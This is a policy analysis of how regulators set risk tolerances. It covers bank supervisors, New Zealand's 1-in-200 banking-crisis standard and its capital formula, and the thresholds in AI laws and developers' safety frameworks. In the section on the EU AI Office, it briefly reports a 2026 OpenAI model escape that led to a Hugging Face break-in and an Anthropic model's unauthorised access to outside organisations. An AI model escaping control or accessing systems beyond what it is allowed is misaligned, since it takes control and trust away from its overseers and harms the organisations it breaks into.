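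Internal audits of this kind go back to at least 2011, when OSFI had auditors examine its risk management. The stated aim was to keep risk "within established risk tolerances". Such audits can establish whether staff follow the procedures and report breaches, but not whether the tolerance was wise. They may also miss a danger that everyone in the agency has overlooked.

### Building a framework in five steps

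Balan and Zamil turn these experiences into a method, which they offer as an illustration and not as an authoritative guide:

1. The agency decides which risks to cover and defines them. It might include only supervisory risk, or add others such as technology and staffing.
2. It chooses a scale and describes what each level means in practice. On a three-level scale, an agency with a high tolerance might rely mostly on documents that banks send in, while one with a low tolerance would inspect them on site more often.
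3. Its leaders write the statements, after an honest review of the agency's staff, powers and budget.
4. Staff choose indicators for each statement and decide what happens when one goes over its limit.
5. The leaders approve the framework and take responsibility for it, and an independent team monitors how supervisors apply it.

Their example is an imaginary supervisor with a tight budget and a duty to intervene early. Its overall tolerance for supervisory risk is moderate, but the tolerance varies with the size of the bank and the stage of the work:

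| Sample statement | What staff would track | What would follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Low tolerance for failing to identify material risks at large banks | Whether teams review all critical areas within the supervisory cycle | Senior managers review what the team chose to examine |
| Moderate tolerance for missing material risks at small banks | How often such risks emerge in areas the team had not planned to examine | The team temporarily loses some of its discretion |
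| Low tolerance for inaccurate ratings of large banks | Share of ratings that internal reviewers revise or overturn, with a limit of perhaps 5–10% | Senior managers discuss the changes, and persistent problems lead to retraining or reassignment |
| Moderate tolerance for imprecise ratings of small banks | The same share, with a limit of perhaps 15–20% | Reviewers examine the reasoning behind the ratings |
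| High tolerance for early intervention, including going to court | Share of material problems on which supervisors act within a set time | Senior managers review any failure to act early |

The OCC's statement had nothing like the second and third columns, which connect a word such as "moderate" to something an auditor can count and require someone to respond. The imaginary supervisor in the table handles the conflict between its two legal risks by accepting a high risk of litigation so that it can act early.

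Balan and Zamil would publish the general statements but consider case by case whether to release the detailed ones. This caution is reasonable because a bank that knew which areas its supervisor tended to skip could hide problems there, and an AI developer could do the same. But if an agency publishes only the general statements, legislators cannot check whether it is meeting them, so an independent auditor with access to the detailed ones would have to check on their behalf.

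Percentages like those in the table can mislead. Suppose a supervisor rates 40 large banks a year and allows reviewers to overturn no more than 10% of the ratings, which is four. If 15% of its ratings typically deserve to be overturned, it will still stay within the limit in about one year in four, by luck. If only 5% do, it will breach the limit about once in 20 years. (These chances assume that errors are independent and that reviewers catch all of them.) The percentage also depends on how willing reviewers are to challenge their colleagues. If they never do, it will be zero, however bad the ratings are. Because the percentage is only an indirect measure of accuracy, an agency would also need to test its reviewers, perhaps by giving them past cases in which the outcome is known.

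### Why the statements are mostly in words

OSFI and the ECB both rely mainly on qualitative statements and use numbers to aid judgement. According to Balan and Zamil, this is because success is hard to define. A supervisor succeeds when it asks the right questions and acts soon enough, both of which are hard to measure. If no bank fails in a given year, the reason may be good supervision or a strong economy.

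This problem is worse for serious failures, because they are rarer and leave less evidence of how often they happen. No deposit-taker has failed in Canada since 1996, so OSFI has no recent failures from which to calculate how often it misses a fatal weakness. Supervisors can count smaller errors, such as ratings that reviewers overturn, but to estimate serious failures from these counts they have to assume that an agency which makes few small errors will also make few large ones. New Zealand's central bank adopted a numerical tolerance for banking crises, but that figure concerned harm to the economy, not the supervisor's own mistakes.

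### Is it an empty exercise?

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, attacked the way banks used risk appetite in a 2009 essay, *The risk management of nothing*. He argued that boards had treated appetite too narrowly, as something they could set at the top and enforce through controls. In his view, an organisation's appetite emerges from a continuing process in which values matter as much as metrics. He also thought risk management had become an exercise in leaving an audit trail, which at worst offered only an illusion of security. A bank could have records showing that every control had worked and still be in danger, particularly from its connections to other firms, which its controls did not cover.

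Power was writing about banks, but his criticism also fits the OCC's statement well. The statement had categories, levels and definitions but little that could have changed a decision, and the agency eventually stopped using it. Balan and Zamil acknowledge that without a supportive culture a statement may remain a formality "with limited influence". OSFI's slow progress on indicators also suggests this danger.

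Some evidence also contradicts Power's view, at least if it is meant to cover all such statements. OSFI lowered its threshold for fines, and ECB teams in the pilot changed what they examined. OSFI's emphasis on the whole financial system partly addresses his complaint about connections between firms. Both agencies also put culture and judgement ahead of metrics, much as he recommended. But nearly all of this evidence comes from the agencies themselves, and OSFI might have toughened its penalties anyway and cited the statement afterwards to justify them.

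An agency that wants an auditable statement will find this criticism hard to avoid, because auditors need the very indicators and records that can become ends in themselves. The sample framework reduces the danger by attaching a consequence to each indicator, although staff may then work to keep the indicator low rather than reduce the risk.

Balan and Zamil's study cannot settle the matter. The senior officials they interviewed had reason to speak well of their own frameworks. Balan and Zamil did not report interviews with junior supervisors or with banks, or compare how quickly the agencies dealt with troubled banks before and after adopting the frameworks. They also chose two frameworks that are still in use and mentioned the abandoned American one only in a footnote. Other agencies might have learned more from a study of why the OCC abandoned its framework than from a third successful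 case.

### Asking ministers which failures to tolerate

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, wants politicians to help decide how much failure to tolerate. In December 2024 the government asked it how it would support economic growth. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, replied the following month in *A new approach to ensure regulators and regulations support growth* (2025). He offered to loosen various rules but asked ministers and Parliament to accept "that there will be failures". Because the FCA had to choose which cases to pursue, he wrote, it would not stop all harm. He suggested that "metrics for tolerable failures" could help.

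At a hearing in March 2025, some Members of Parliament asked whether talk of trade-offs simply meant accepting more harm to consumers (Beyond the Vote, *Committee oral evidence*, 2025). Rathi repeated the request to the Treasury Committee in June (Gerace, *UK finance ministry asked again about ‘tolerable failure’ amid pro-growth push*, 2025). The FCA also called for an open discussion of risk appetite across the system, "including metrics", in its reply to a House of Lords committee (FCA).

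By July the idea had broadened. In the FCA's *Response from the Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), Rathi referred to metrics for "tolerable failures" or "tolerable harm", to weigh the benefits of extra risk against the failures and consumer harm that might follow. A tolerable level of failure by the FCA in choosing its cases would be an institutional risk appetite, whereas a tolerable level of harm from riskier mortgages, which the FCA was also discussing, would be closer to a tolerability limit. The argument for leaving the level of harm to elected politicians is stronger. If ministers agreed to one figure for both, nobody could tell afterwards whether people had lost money because of a risk Parliament had accepted or because the regulator had done its job badly.

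No metrics appear to have followed. An FCA executive conceded in City AM's *FCA* that it can be difficult to put numbers on what is meant. HM Treasury's *Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the official record of Rathi's performance review with a Treasury minister in February 2026, does not mention the topic. The FCA does measure some of its performance precisely. In January 2025 it reported that it met the legal deadline for authorising firms in 98.5% of cases. It has no comparable figure for how many firms it authorised but should have rejected, so ministers who want faster decisions can see the benefit of taking more risk but not the downside.

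## New Zealand's central bank: one banking crisis in 200 years

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand, the country's central bank and bank supervisor, proposed in *Capital Review Paper 4* (2018) that a banking crisis should happen no more than once in 200 years. It used this numerical tolerance to work out how much of their shareholders' money banks must put at risk. It adopted the tolerance in 2019, then replaced the number with a statement in words in 2025, when it loosened the rules.

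### The tolerance and the capital rules

A bank gets its money from its owners and from creditors, who include depositors. The owners' money, called capital, absorbs losses first, and if losses exceed it, the bank is insolvent. Regulators care most about Tier 1 capital, which is mainly ordinary shares and retained profits. They measure it against risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones.

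The Reserve Bank began its review in March 2017. In the speech that opened it, *Review of bank capital requirements*, Spencer defended high capital, arguing that New Zealand's risks were relatively high and its supervisors intervened little. The 2018 paper proposed raising required Tier 1 capital from 8.5% of risk-weighted assets to 16% for the largest banks and 15% for the rest. The Reserve Bank expected this to cost banks about 70% of their profits over five years. In its final decision in 2019, it set the requirement at 16% for the largest banks, as proposed, and 14% for smaller ones.

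The Reserve Bank of New Zealand worded its tolerance in different ways, and an auditor would have to know which version applied. In a speech in November 2018, the Reserve Bank assumed that the country would accept at most one crisis of the whole banking system in 200 years. In the paper published a month later, it asked for enough capital to cover losses of a size that might occur once in 200 years. In 2025 it said it had meant a shock big enough to wipe out the whole system's capital, and that a 1-in-50-year shock might still bring down some banks. Yet its staff had written in a 2019 memo, later released as *Capital Review* (2022), that the failure of any one of the largest banks would be a systemic crisis. On that view, a 1-in-50-year shock that brought down one large bank would breach the tolerance.

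### From loan losses to a capital ratio

Guthrie (2019), in *Capital Review Background Paper*, set out the calculation for the Reserve Bank. It treats the whole banking system as one bank with one pool of loans, and needs three assumptions: the share of borrowers who default in an average year (D), the share of each defaulted loan that the bank loses (L), and how strongly defaults move together (R, the default correlation). The formula is:

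capital = L × N[(G(D) + √R × G(0.995)) ÷ √(1 − R)] − D × L

N converts a position on the bell curve into a probability, and G does the reverse. The 0.995 is the tolerance, meaning capital must be sufficient in 99.5% of years, or all but one in 200.

One of Guthrie's examples assumes that 2.25% of borrowers default in an average year, that banks lose 40% of each defaulted loan and that the correlation is 0.3. The calculation then has four steps:

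1. In the worst year in 200, about 24% of borrowers default.
2. Banks lose 40% of those loans, or 9.6% of everything they have lent.
3. They have already set money aside for an average year's losses, which are 2.25% × 40%, or 0.9%. That leaves 8.7% for capital to absorb.
4. The Reserve Bank added 0.6% for other dangers, such as trading losses, which brought the total to 9.3%.

It repeated the exercise with many combinations of assumptions and settled on a range of 9–10% of total lending and other exposures, equivalent to 14.5–16% of risk-weighted assets. It then chose the top of that range. The preferred figures were slightly higher than those the simulations produced most often.

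### How one assumption moves the answer

Defaults move together because a recession hurts many borrowers at once. If they were unrelated, a large banking system would lose about the same amount every year and would need very little capital. With a correlation of 0.2, about 17% of borrowers default in the worst year in 200, and with a correlation of 0.4, about 31% do. Both correlations were within the range the Reserve Bank considered reasonable.

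The table starts from Guthrie's example and changes one assumption at a time. Guthrie published some of the results, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Assumption changed | Capital needed, as a share of total exposures |
|---|---|
| None | 9.3% |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 6.5% |
| Correlation of 0.4 | 12.3% |
| 1.5% of borrowers default in an average year | 7.3% |
| 3% of borrowers default in an average year | 10.9% |
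| Banks lose 35% of each defaulted loan | 8.2% |
| Banks lose 50% of each defaulted loan | 11.4% |
| Tolerance of one crisis in 100 years | 7.4% |
| Tolerance of one crisis in 1,000 years | 13.9% |

Raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.4 adds almost six percentage points, or more than NZ$32 billion on the system's 2018 exposures of NZ$565 billion. Moving from one crisis in 100 years to one in 200 adds only about two points. The correlation therefore mattered more than the crisis frequency that the public was asked to debate, and was supported by less evidence. The Reserve Bank had no New Zealand crisis from which to measure the correlation, so it relied on the link between property prices and the economy, and on values in existing rules.

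The same uncertainty appears when capital is fixed and the formula is used to estimate how often crises occur. With capital of 9.3%, the formula gives one crisis in about 900 years if the correlation is 0.2 and one in about 90 if it is 0.4. For a system with 9.8% capital, Guthrie varied only the default rate and got a yearly chance of a crisis between 0.18% (1 in 560) and 0.71% (1 in 140). An AI agency that relied on several safeguards would have a similar problem, because its estimate of the risk would depend on how likely the safeguards were to fail together.

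The capital ratio at least gave supervisors a proxy that they could read from a bank's accounts, although they could not check whether a ratio of 16% would limit crises to one every 200 years.

### Why 200 years?

Guthrie conceded that the Reserve Bank had no evidence of how many banking crises New Zealanders would tolerate, and called 1 in 200 a "starting assumption". There were precedents in financial regulation. European insurers must have enough capital to cover their losses in all but one year in 200, New Zealand's insurers must be able to survive a 1-in-1,000-year earthquake loss, and the international formula for bank capital also uses 1 in 1,000. These precedents support a figure in the hundreds, but most of them concern the failure of a single firm, which does less damage than the collapse of a country's banking system.

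The economic argument was stronger. More capital makes crises rarer but may make loans more expensive, which reduces investment. In the Reserve Bank's central case, a crisis costs 63% of a year's GDP, and each extra percentage point of capital, measured against total exposures, costs 0.081% of GDP. Going from one crisis in 100 years to one in 200 would cost about 0.15% of GDP and avoid expected losses of 0.32% (half a percentage point of probability times 63%). Going further, to one in 1,000, would cost another 0.37% and avoid only 0.25%. One in 200 was therefore close to the best choice based on output alone. But estimates of the cost of a crisis varied widely. At 20% of GDP, the lowest the Reserve Bank considered, even the move from one in 100 to one in 200 would cost more than it saved.

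The Reserve Bank was prepared to give up some output for stability because people dislike risk. Its policy was to require enough capital to meet the tolerance first, then add more only if that would not reduce expected output. Guthrie also cited evidence of social harm. In 26 European countries, each one-point rise in unemployment was associated with a 0.8% rise in suicides among people under 65, and a 10% fall in British house prices was associated with a 5% rise in couples separating. Such findings are a good reason to be stricter than GDP alone would justify, but nobody can derive an acceptable frequency of crises from them.

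The Reserve Bank hoped consultation would reveal what the public thought. It later said its tolerance was in line with the views of focus groups, but it had proposed the number before it had that evidence.

### What banks and outside reviewers objected to

Banks and other critics argued that the Reserve Bank had chosen a pessimistic value for every input, and that these choices compounded each other. For example, it had estimated yearly defaults partly from the stock of bad loans, which includes loans that went bad in earlier years. Its range for losses on defaulted loans started at 35%, although its own 2017 stress test, which simulated a severe downturn, had produced 31%. Critics also said that crises in countries such as Iceland and South Korea were barely relevant to New Zealand's simpler banks.

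Critics also challenged the case for change more directly, arguing that New Zealand's banks might already meet the tolerance once differences in how countries weight risky assets were taken into account. Overseas studies had found that banks would need Tier 1 capital of about 16% to limit crises to one in 200 years, but New Zealand's risk weights were relatively strict. In the 2019 memo, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's staff accepted that this criticism seemed fair for a few studies, including one from the Bank of England. That study estimated the yearly chance of a crisis at about 0.3% for banks with capital of 6% of total exposures, and New Zealand's banks had around 7%.

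The economist David Miles, one of the outside experts who reviewed the proposals, thought 16% was probably more than the tolerance required, but he found it defensible because the Reserve Bank had made optimistic assumptions elsewhere. It assumed that a bank fails only when its capital reaches zero, whereas lenders would probably abandon it sooner. It may also have underestimated the cost of a crisis. If a crisis permanently lowered incomes by 10%, and future losses were discounted at 3% a year, the total cost would be about 330% of GDP, not 63%. An earlier study Miles co-wrote had favoured capital of 16–20%.

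His conclusion let the Reserve Bank defend the 16% capital ratio as good for the economy, but it weakened the ratio's link to the tolerance of one crisis in 200 years. The bank's staff replied that more realistic inputs, combined with a stricter definition of failure, produced the same range of capital ratios. They also admitted that some inputs were too conservative, partly to compensate for the model's limitations.

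New Zealand's own history could not settle the argument. The country had had no systemic banking crisis since the Second World War, although the government had to rescue one large bank after heavy losses around 1990. If the true chance of a crisis were 1 in 200 a year, the probability of 70 years without one would be 70%; if it were 1 in 50, the probability would still be 24%. Miles asked whether the country's banks had come through the 2007–08 crisis because they were unusually stable or because they were lucky.

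### The 2025 review and the role of ministers

By 2025, new legislation had given the Reserve Bank better tools for dealing with failing banks and made its board responsible for setting its risk appetite. In December 2024 the finance minister, Nicola Willis, had issued a new Financial Policy Remit, which the Reserve Bank must have regard to. In it she asked for competition and efficiency alongside stability, and accepted that individual institutions will sometimes fail. The remit does not set capital ratios. The Commerce Commission and a parliamentary committee had also heard complaints that the capital rules held back competition.

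The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *2025 Review of key capital settings*, a consultation paper issued in August 2025, abandoned the 1-in-200 standard and offered options based on "a higher risk appetite". One reason was that the Reserve Bank knew of no other country that used such a measure, which is a weak objection because an unusual measure may still be useful. The better reason was that the new tools could make a crisis less costly without making it rarer, and a single frequency would not reflect the lower cost. But the Reserve Bank could have kept the frequency and added a second figure for severity.

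Willis said the proposals reflected the remit, RNZ reported in *Reserve Bank begins consultation on amount of capital banks should hold* (2025). Martien Lubberink, a finance expert at Victoria University, told RNZ they could be read as "a response to populist calls" from the minister, but also thought many made good sense. The remit gave elected politicians a legitimate say in the balance between stability and cheaper credit. As the Reserve Bank described it, however, the remit allowed for individual firms to fail, which is different from accepting more frequent national crises.

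The Reserve Bank announced its decisions on 17 December:

| Requirement, as a share of risk-weighted assets | 2019 decision | 2025 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 capital, largest banks | 16% | 12% |
| Tier 1 capital, smaller banks | 14% | 11% |
| Total including loss-absorbing debt, largest banks | 18% | 21% |
| Total, smaller banks | 16% | 14% |

The amount of shareholders' money that banks must have fell by less than the drop from 16% to 12% suggests, because the 2019 rules let banks meet 2.5 points of the requirement with other instruments, such as preference shares. The largest banks must also issue extra debt to their Australian parent companies. If a bank gets into trouble, this debt can be cancelled or turned into shares to rebuild its capital. ANZ (2025), whose New Zealand bank is one of the four largest, welcomed the decision. The Reserve Bank's three international experts had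 generally advised against using this kind of debt.

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's decision document, *2025 Review of key capital settings*, concluded that less shareholder capital would make crises more likely, but that the benefit of cheaper loans would outweigh that harm. It put the net benefit at 0.12% of GDP a year, within a range from a loss of 0.02% to a gain of 0.19%. The Reserve Bank also found a net benefit in 2019, when it tightened the rules.

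The new risk appetite framework replaces the 1-in-200 target with a "low (but not extremely low)" likelihood of failure, and attaches no frequency to either "low" or "extremely low". In 2018, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand argued in *Higher capital better for banking* that tolerating more frequent failures "must be an explicit decision made with full understanding of the consequences". The 2025 decision explicitly accepted more risk, but the public cannot tell from the framework how much more. The old number was hard to verify, but with it in place the Reserve Bank would have had to announce a new one or explain how weaker capital rules still met it.

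The new rules were still incomplete in 2026. The Reserve Bank published its detailed response to 43 submissions in February, according to its *Review of key capital settings* (2025) page, and had set a target of 1 October for the first changes. In late September, its *Deposit Takers News September 2026* (2026) still listed a consultation on risk weights as upcoming, so it is unclear whether all of those changes took effect on time. The full rules are due to begin in December 2028. The rating agency Fitch has already moved its outlook for the four largest banks to positive because of the rules, according to News Wire's *Fitch puts ANZ, ASB, BNZ and Westpac on positive outlook* (2026). But Fitch rates how likely those banks are to repay their creditors, and closer ties to their Australian parents could improve that without making a crisis in New Zealand less likely.

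## AI laws and developers' frameworks: thresholds in place of stated tolerances

The main AI laws and the leading developers' safety frameworks do not state an acceptable probability of catastrophe. The EU's Code of Practice lets each developer write its own acceptance criteria. Laws in California and New York define a catastrophe by deaths and financial damage but do not say how likely one may be. Developers rely mostly on capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that trigger safeguards or a halt. These choices still imply some tolerance for catastrophe, but outsiders cannot find it in the documents, whereas they could find New Zealand's stated tolerance of one crisis in 200 years.

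### What the EU Code asks developers to write

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale risks specific to these models' capabilities. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that offers one way to comply. Independent experts spent nine months drafting its part on catastrophic risks, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

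Each signatory must write a framework that covers at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The signatory must estimate the probability and severity of each risk but may do so in words. One of the Code's examples combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". Its numerical example uses placeholders, "X-Y%" for the probability and "X-Y EUR" for the damage.

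The framework must also set out and justify "systemic risk acceptance criteria". For the four listed risks, these criteria are tiers. The developer defines each tier by what a model can do, and may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the developer decides in advance how it will treat a more capable model. The developer must also outline the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached.

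The Code does not specify how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that developers choose the level themselves, but that setting the criteria in advance stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. Developers may still revise their frameworks, which weakens this protection, but they must record how and why they did so and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days. The Office would therefore see that a developer had loosened its tolerance, provided the criteria were clear enough to show the change.

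### Safety margins and the decision to proceed

A signatory has to apply its criteria with a safety margin. In an invented example, a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can guide novices through 60% of the steps in making a pathogen. Earlier models scored up to 10 points higher after users learned to prompt them well, and the company expects later updates to add another 10. It should therefore strengthen the safeguards when a model scores 40%. The Code requires the margin to allow for both kinds of increase and for the chance that people will get round the safeguards, but it does not set the margin's size.

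A margin makes the company act sooner, and the 40% score determines when the safeguards go on, but neither indicates how likely an attack still is once they are in place.

Under the Code, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it has not, or can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must make sure they are acceptable and will stay so before going ahead. It may have to withhold, restrict or recall the model, and it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. On paper this is as strict as HSE's rule for the unacceptable region, but the company that wants to proceed has written the test itself, whereas HSE published its own limits.

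The Code requires each risk from a model to be acceptable, and also the overall risk. This is sensible but hard to do with tiers, because there is no obvious way to add a biology test score to a hacking test score. If a company had probabilities for a biological attack and a cyberattack, it could add them, at least roughly.

Under the Code, developers have lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. For instance, they need not publish a summary of the new model's safety report. The older model can serve as a reference if, among other conditions, it was on the market before the Code appeared or has been through a full assessment. The lighter duties save effort on minor variants, but a similar model still adds a similar risk of its own, so the total risk grows with each release.

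The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who drafted the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to narrow the scope to the most capable models. That would reduce paperwork, but nobody would add up the risk from the remaining models.

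### What the AI Office can check

A signatory must give the AI Office its full framework, and a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. The Office may allow an extra 15 business days if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim version. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what margins the company used and what would undermine its reasoning. It must also compare the risk with and without safeguards, and include at least five random samples from each relevant test. Companies normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. The public gets at most a summary of the framework and reports.

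An auditor could use these documents to check whether a company defined measurable tiers, applied a margin and followed its own rule. To judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable, the auditor would also need a standard to compare it with. The Office could reject a company's justification as inadequate and use its new powers to order changes or impose fines. If it did so repeatedly, its decisions would amount to a tolerance, built up case by case. Companies might learn roughly what level of risk the Office would accept, but legislators and the public probably would not, because the reports are confidential.

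The Office has few people to do this. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, whereas the drafters recommended a safety unit of 100.

Its first test concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026, the OpenAI escape that led to the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and that formal investigations could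 open that month.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. These all concern safeguards and procedure. An investigation could find that a company's security was poor without anyone having to decide what chance of an escape would have been tolerable.

### Catastrophe in deaths and dollars

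California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model that escapes its developer's or user's control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

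New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended Act uses California's figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The original New York bill also barred a developer from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This ban came closer to an acceptance criterion than any other American provision described here. It set no numerical limit, but courts could have defined "unreasonable" over time, much as British courts did with "reasonably practicable". The amendments replaced the ban with California's approach, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

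In California, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but it is unclear what would count as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Such fines can discourage precise commitments, because a company that promises to stop at a measurable point takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by promising to "consider" stopping.

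Some developers have published severity figures of their own:

| Source of the definition | People harmed | Economic damage | Acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | None stated |
| RAISE Act as first passed | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | None stated ("unreasonable risk") |
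| xAI's framework (August 2025) | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion | None stated |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None stated |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | No figure | Each developer decides |

An attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under California's law but would fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The choice of severity therefore matters, but a limit also needs a maximum frequency. HSE's limit for large accidents starts at 50 deaths and sets a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. California's law sets no maximum frequency, so its figures of 50 people and $1 billion determine which dangers a company must plan for but do not limit how much danger it may impose. If one developer put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another put it at 1 in a million, they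 could argue over whether each risk was "material", but the law would not forbid either of them to release the model.

Federal policy has not set a tolerance either, and the voluntary federal testing scheme does not appear to include one. The state definitions may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his administration's policy.

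### From the Seoul commitments to company frameworks

In May 2024, developers had promised something closer to a tolerance. At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to seek the views of trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate.

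The commitments allowed companies to define their thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways, and almost all chose capabilities. Stelling and colleagues found that 12 companies had published frameworks and that six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had signed the commitments but had not published one.

A capability threshold requires a company to have specified safeguards once its model can do a specified dangerous thing. One of Meta's scenarios, for example, is a model that can break into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish without human help. Testers can set up such a network and see whether the model succeeds.

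OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reached the Critical level of self-improvement might produce a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. If a generation took a year in 2024, the threshold would be about ten weeks. OpenAI said it would "halt further development" at Critical levels until it had adequate safeguards. The framework defines severe harm numerically but doesn't state how much of the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. It makes OpenAI's leaders responsible for decisions "including accepting residual risks", and the board's safety committee can overrule them.

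Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* began as a promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 2.2, from May 2025, described acceptable risk only in words. For models that might help people make weapons, safeguards had to make it "highly unlikely" that a realistic attacker could consistently extract information that greatly increased the ability to cause a catastrophe. The policy could have put a number on each of these terms.

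In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3, which removed its commitment to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It explained the change at length, which let outsiders dispute it. But a limit has little force if the company doesn't have to stop when it reaches that limit, and the Seoul commitments had included a commitment to stop.

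Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". Version 3.0, from September 2025, did not define "heightened" or "severe". It also had levels for models that might act against their developers' intentions, but described these as exploratory and said "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". That is unusually candid, but it means the framework set no tolerance, even in words, for the risk of losing control of a model.

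Version 3.0 was also vaguer than version 2.0, which had set a threshold for models that substantially accelerated AI research and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates". xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework and removed them from the final version of August 2025. A month earlier it had released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the draft's thresholds. Outsiders could notice this because the thresholds were precise, but xAI was free to delete them.

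### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its own decisions, and each of these four areas counted for a quarter of the total mark. The researchers scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving lower marks for wording such as "may consider" than for firm commitments. Two reviewers checked all the scores for consistency.

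| Company | Overall score | Score for analysing and evaluating risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 17% |
| Best mark on each criterion, combined | 54% | 39% |

The last row shows what a company would score if it copied its competitors' best practice on every point. The score is 75% for governance, because companies can borrow risk committees and audits from other industries. It is only 39% for analysis, which suggests there is less to copy in that area.

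One criterion measured whether a company expressed its risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability. No company scored more than 10%. OpenAI and Magic, a smaller developer, scored 10% for partly quantifying severe harm, and Meta scored the same for saying it hoped the field would learn to quantify risks. Companies did better on a separate criterion that allowed tolerances to be stated in words. Meta scored 75% on that one for listing the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams. Almost no company described how it had arrived at its tolerance or whether it had consulted anyone outside the company.

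The criterion could be better, because multiplying severity by probability treats a rare disaster like a more frequent small accident with the same average toll. A limit on catastrophic harm needs a separate maximum probability for each level of severity, as on HSE's graphs.

The frameworks were no more precise about safeguards. No company scored above 10% for numerical targets on misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards may succeed. No company showed in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a stated tolerance.

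The study's researchers read only the published frameworks, so a company with careful private practices and a short document would score badly. They also checked whether commitments existed, not whether they were good, so a company could earn marks for a clear threshold set far too high. Marks also depend on judgement. Meta slightly outscored Google DeepMind here, while AI Lab Watch, an assessment that looked at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, and the study took its criteria from a proposal whose lead author was also an author of the study. Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2 of its framework and may not fit version 3. These limits cast little doubt on the finding about numerical tolerances, because anyone can check whether a framework contains one.

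### Can a threshold replace a tolerance?

Developers have a good practical reason to use capability thresholds. A company can test whether a model gives useful instructions for growing a pathogen, which gives staff a definite result to act on. To estimate the yearly probability of a resulting pandemic, it would also need to know how many people want to cause one, how many would use the model and how often they would fail for other reasons. With no record of such attacks, two competent analysts' estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred.

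Difficulty in estimating likelihood can also become a reason to ignore a risk. Cohere, a Canadian developer, left autonomous and self-replicating AI out of its framework partly because studies of how likely such harm is were "limited in their methodological maturity". When the likelihood is unclear, HSE concentrates on the consequences instead.

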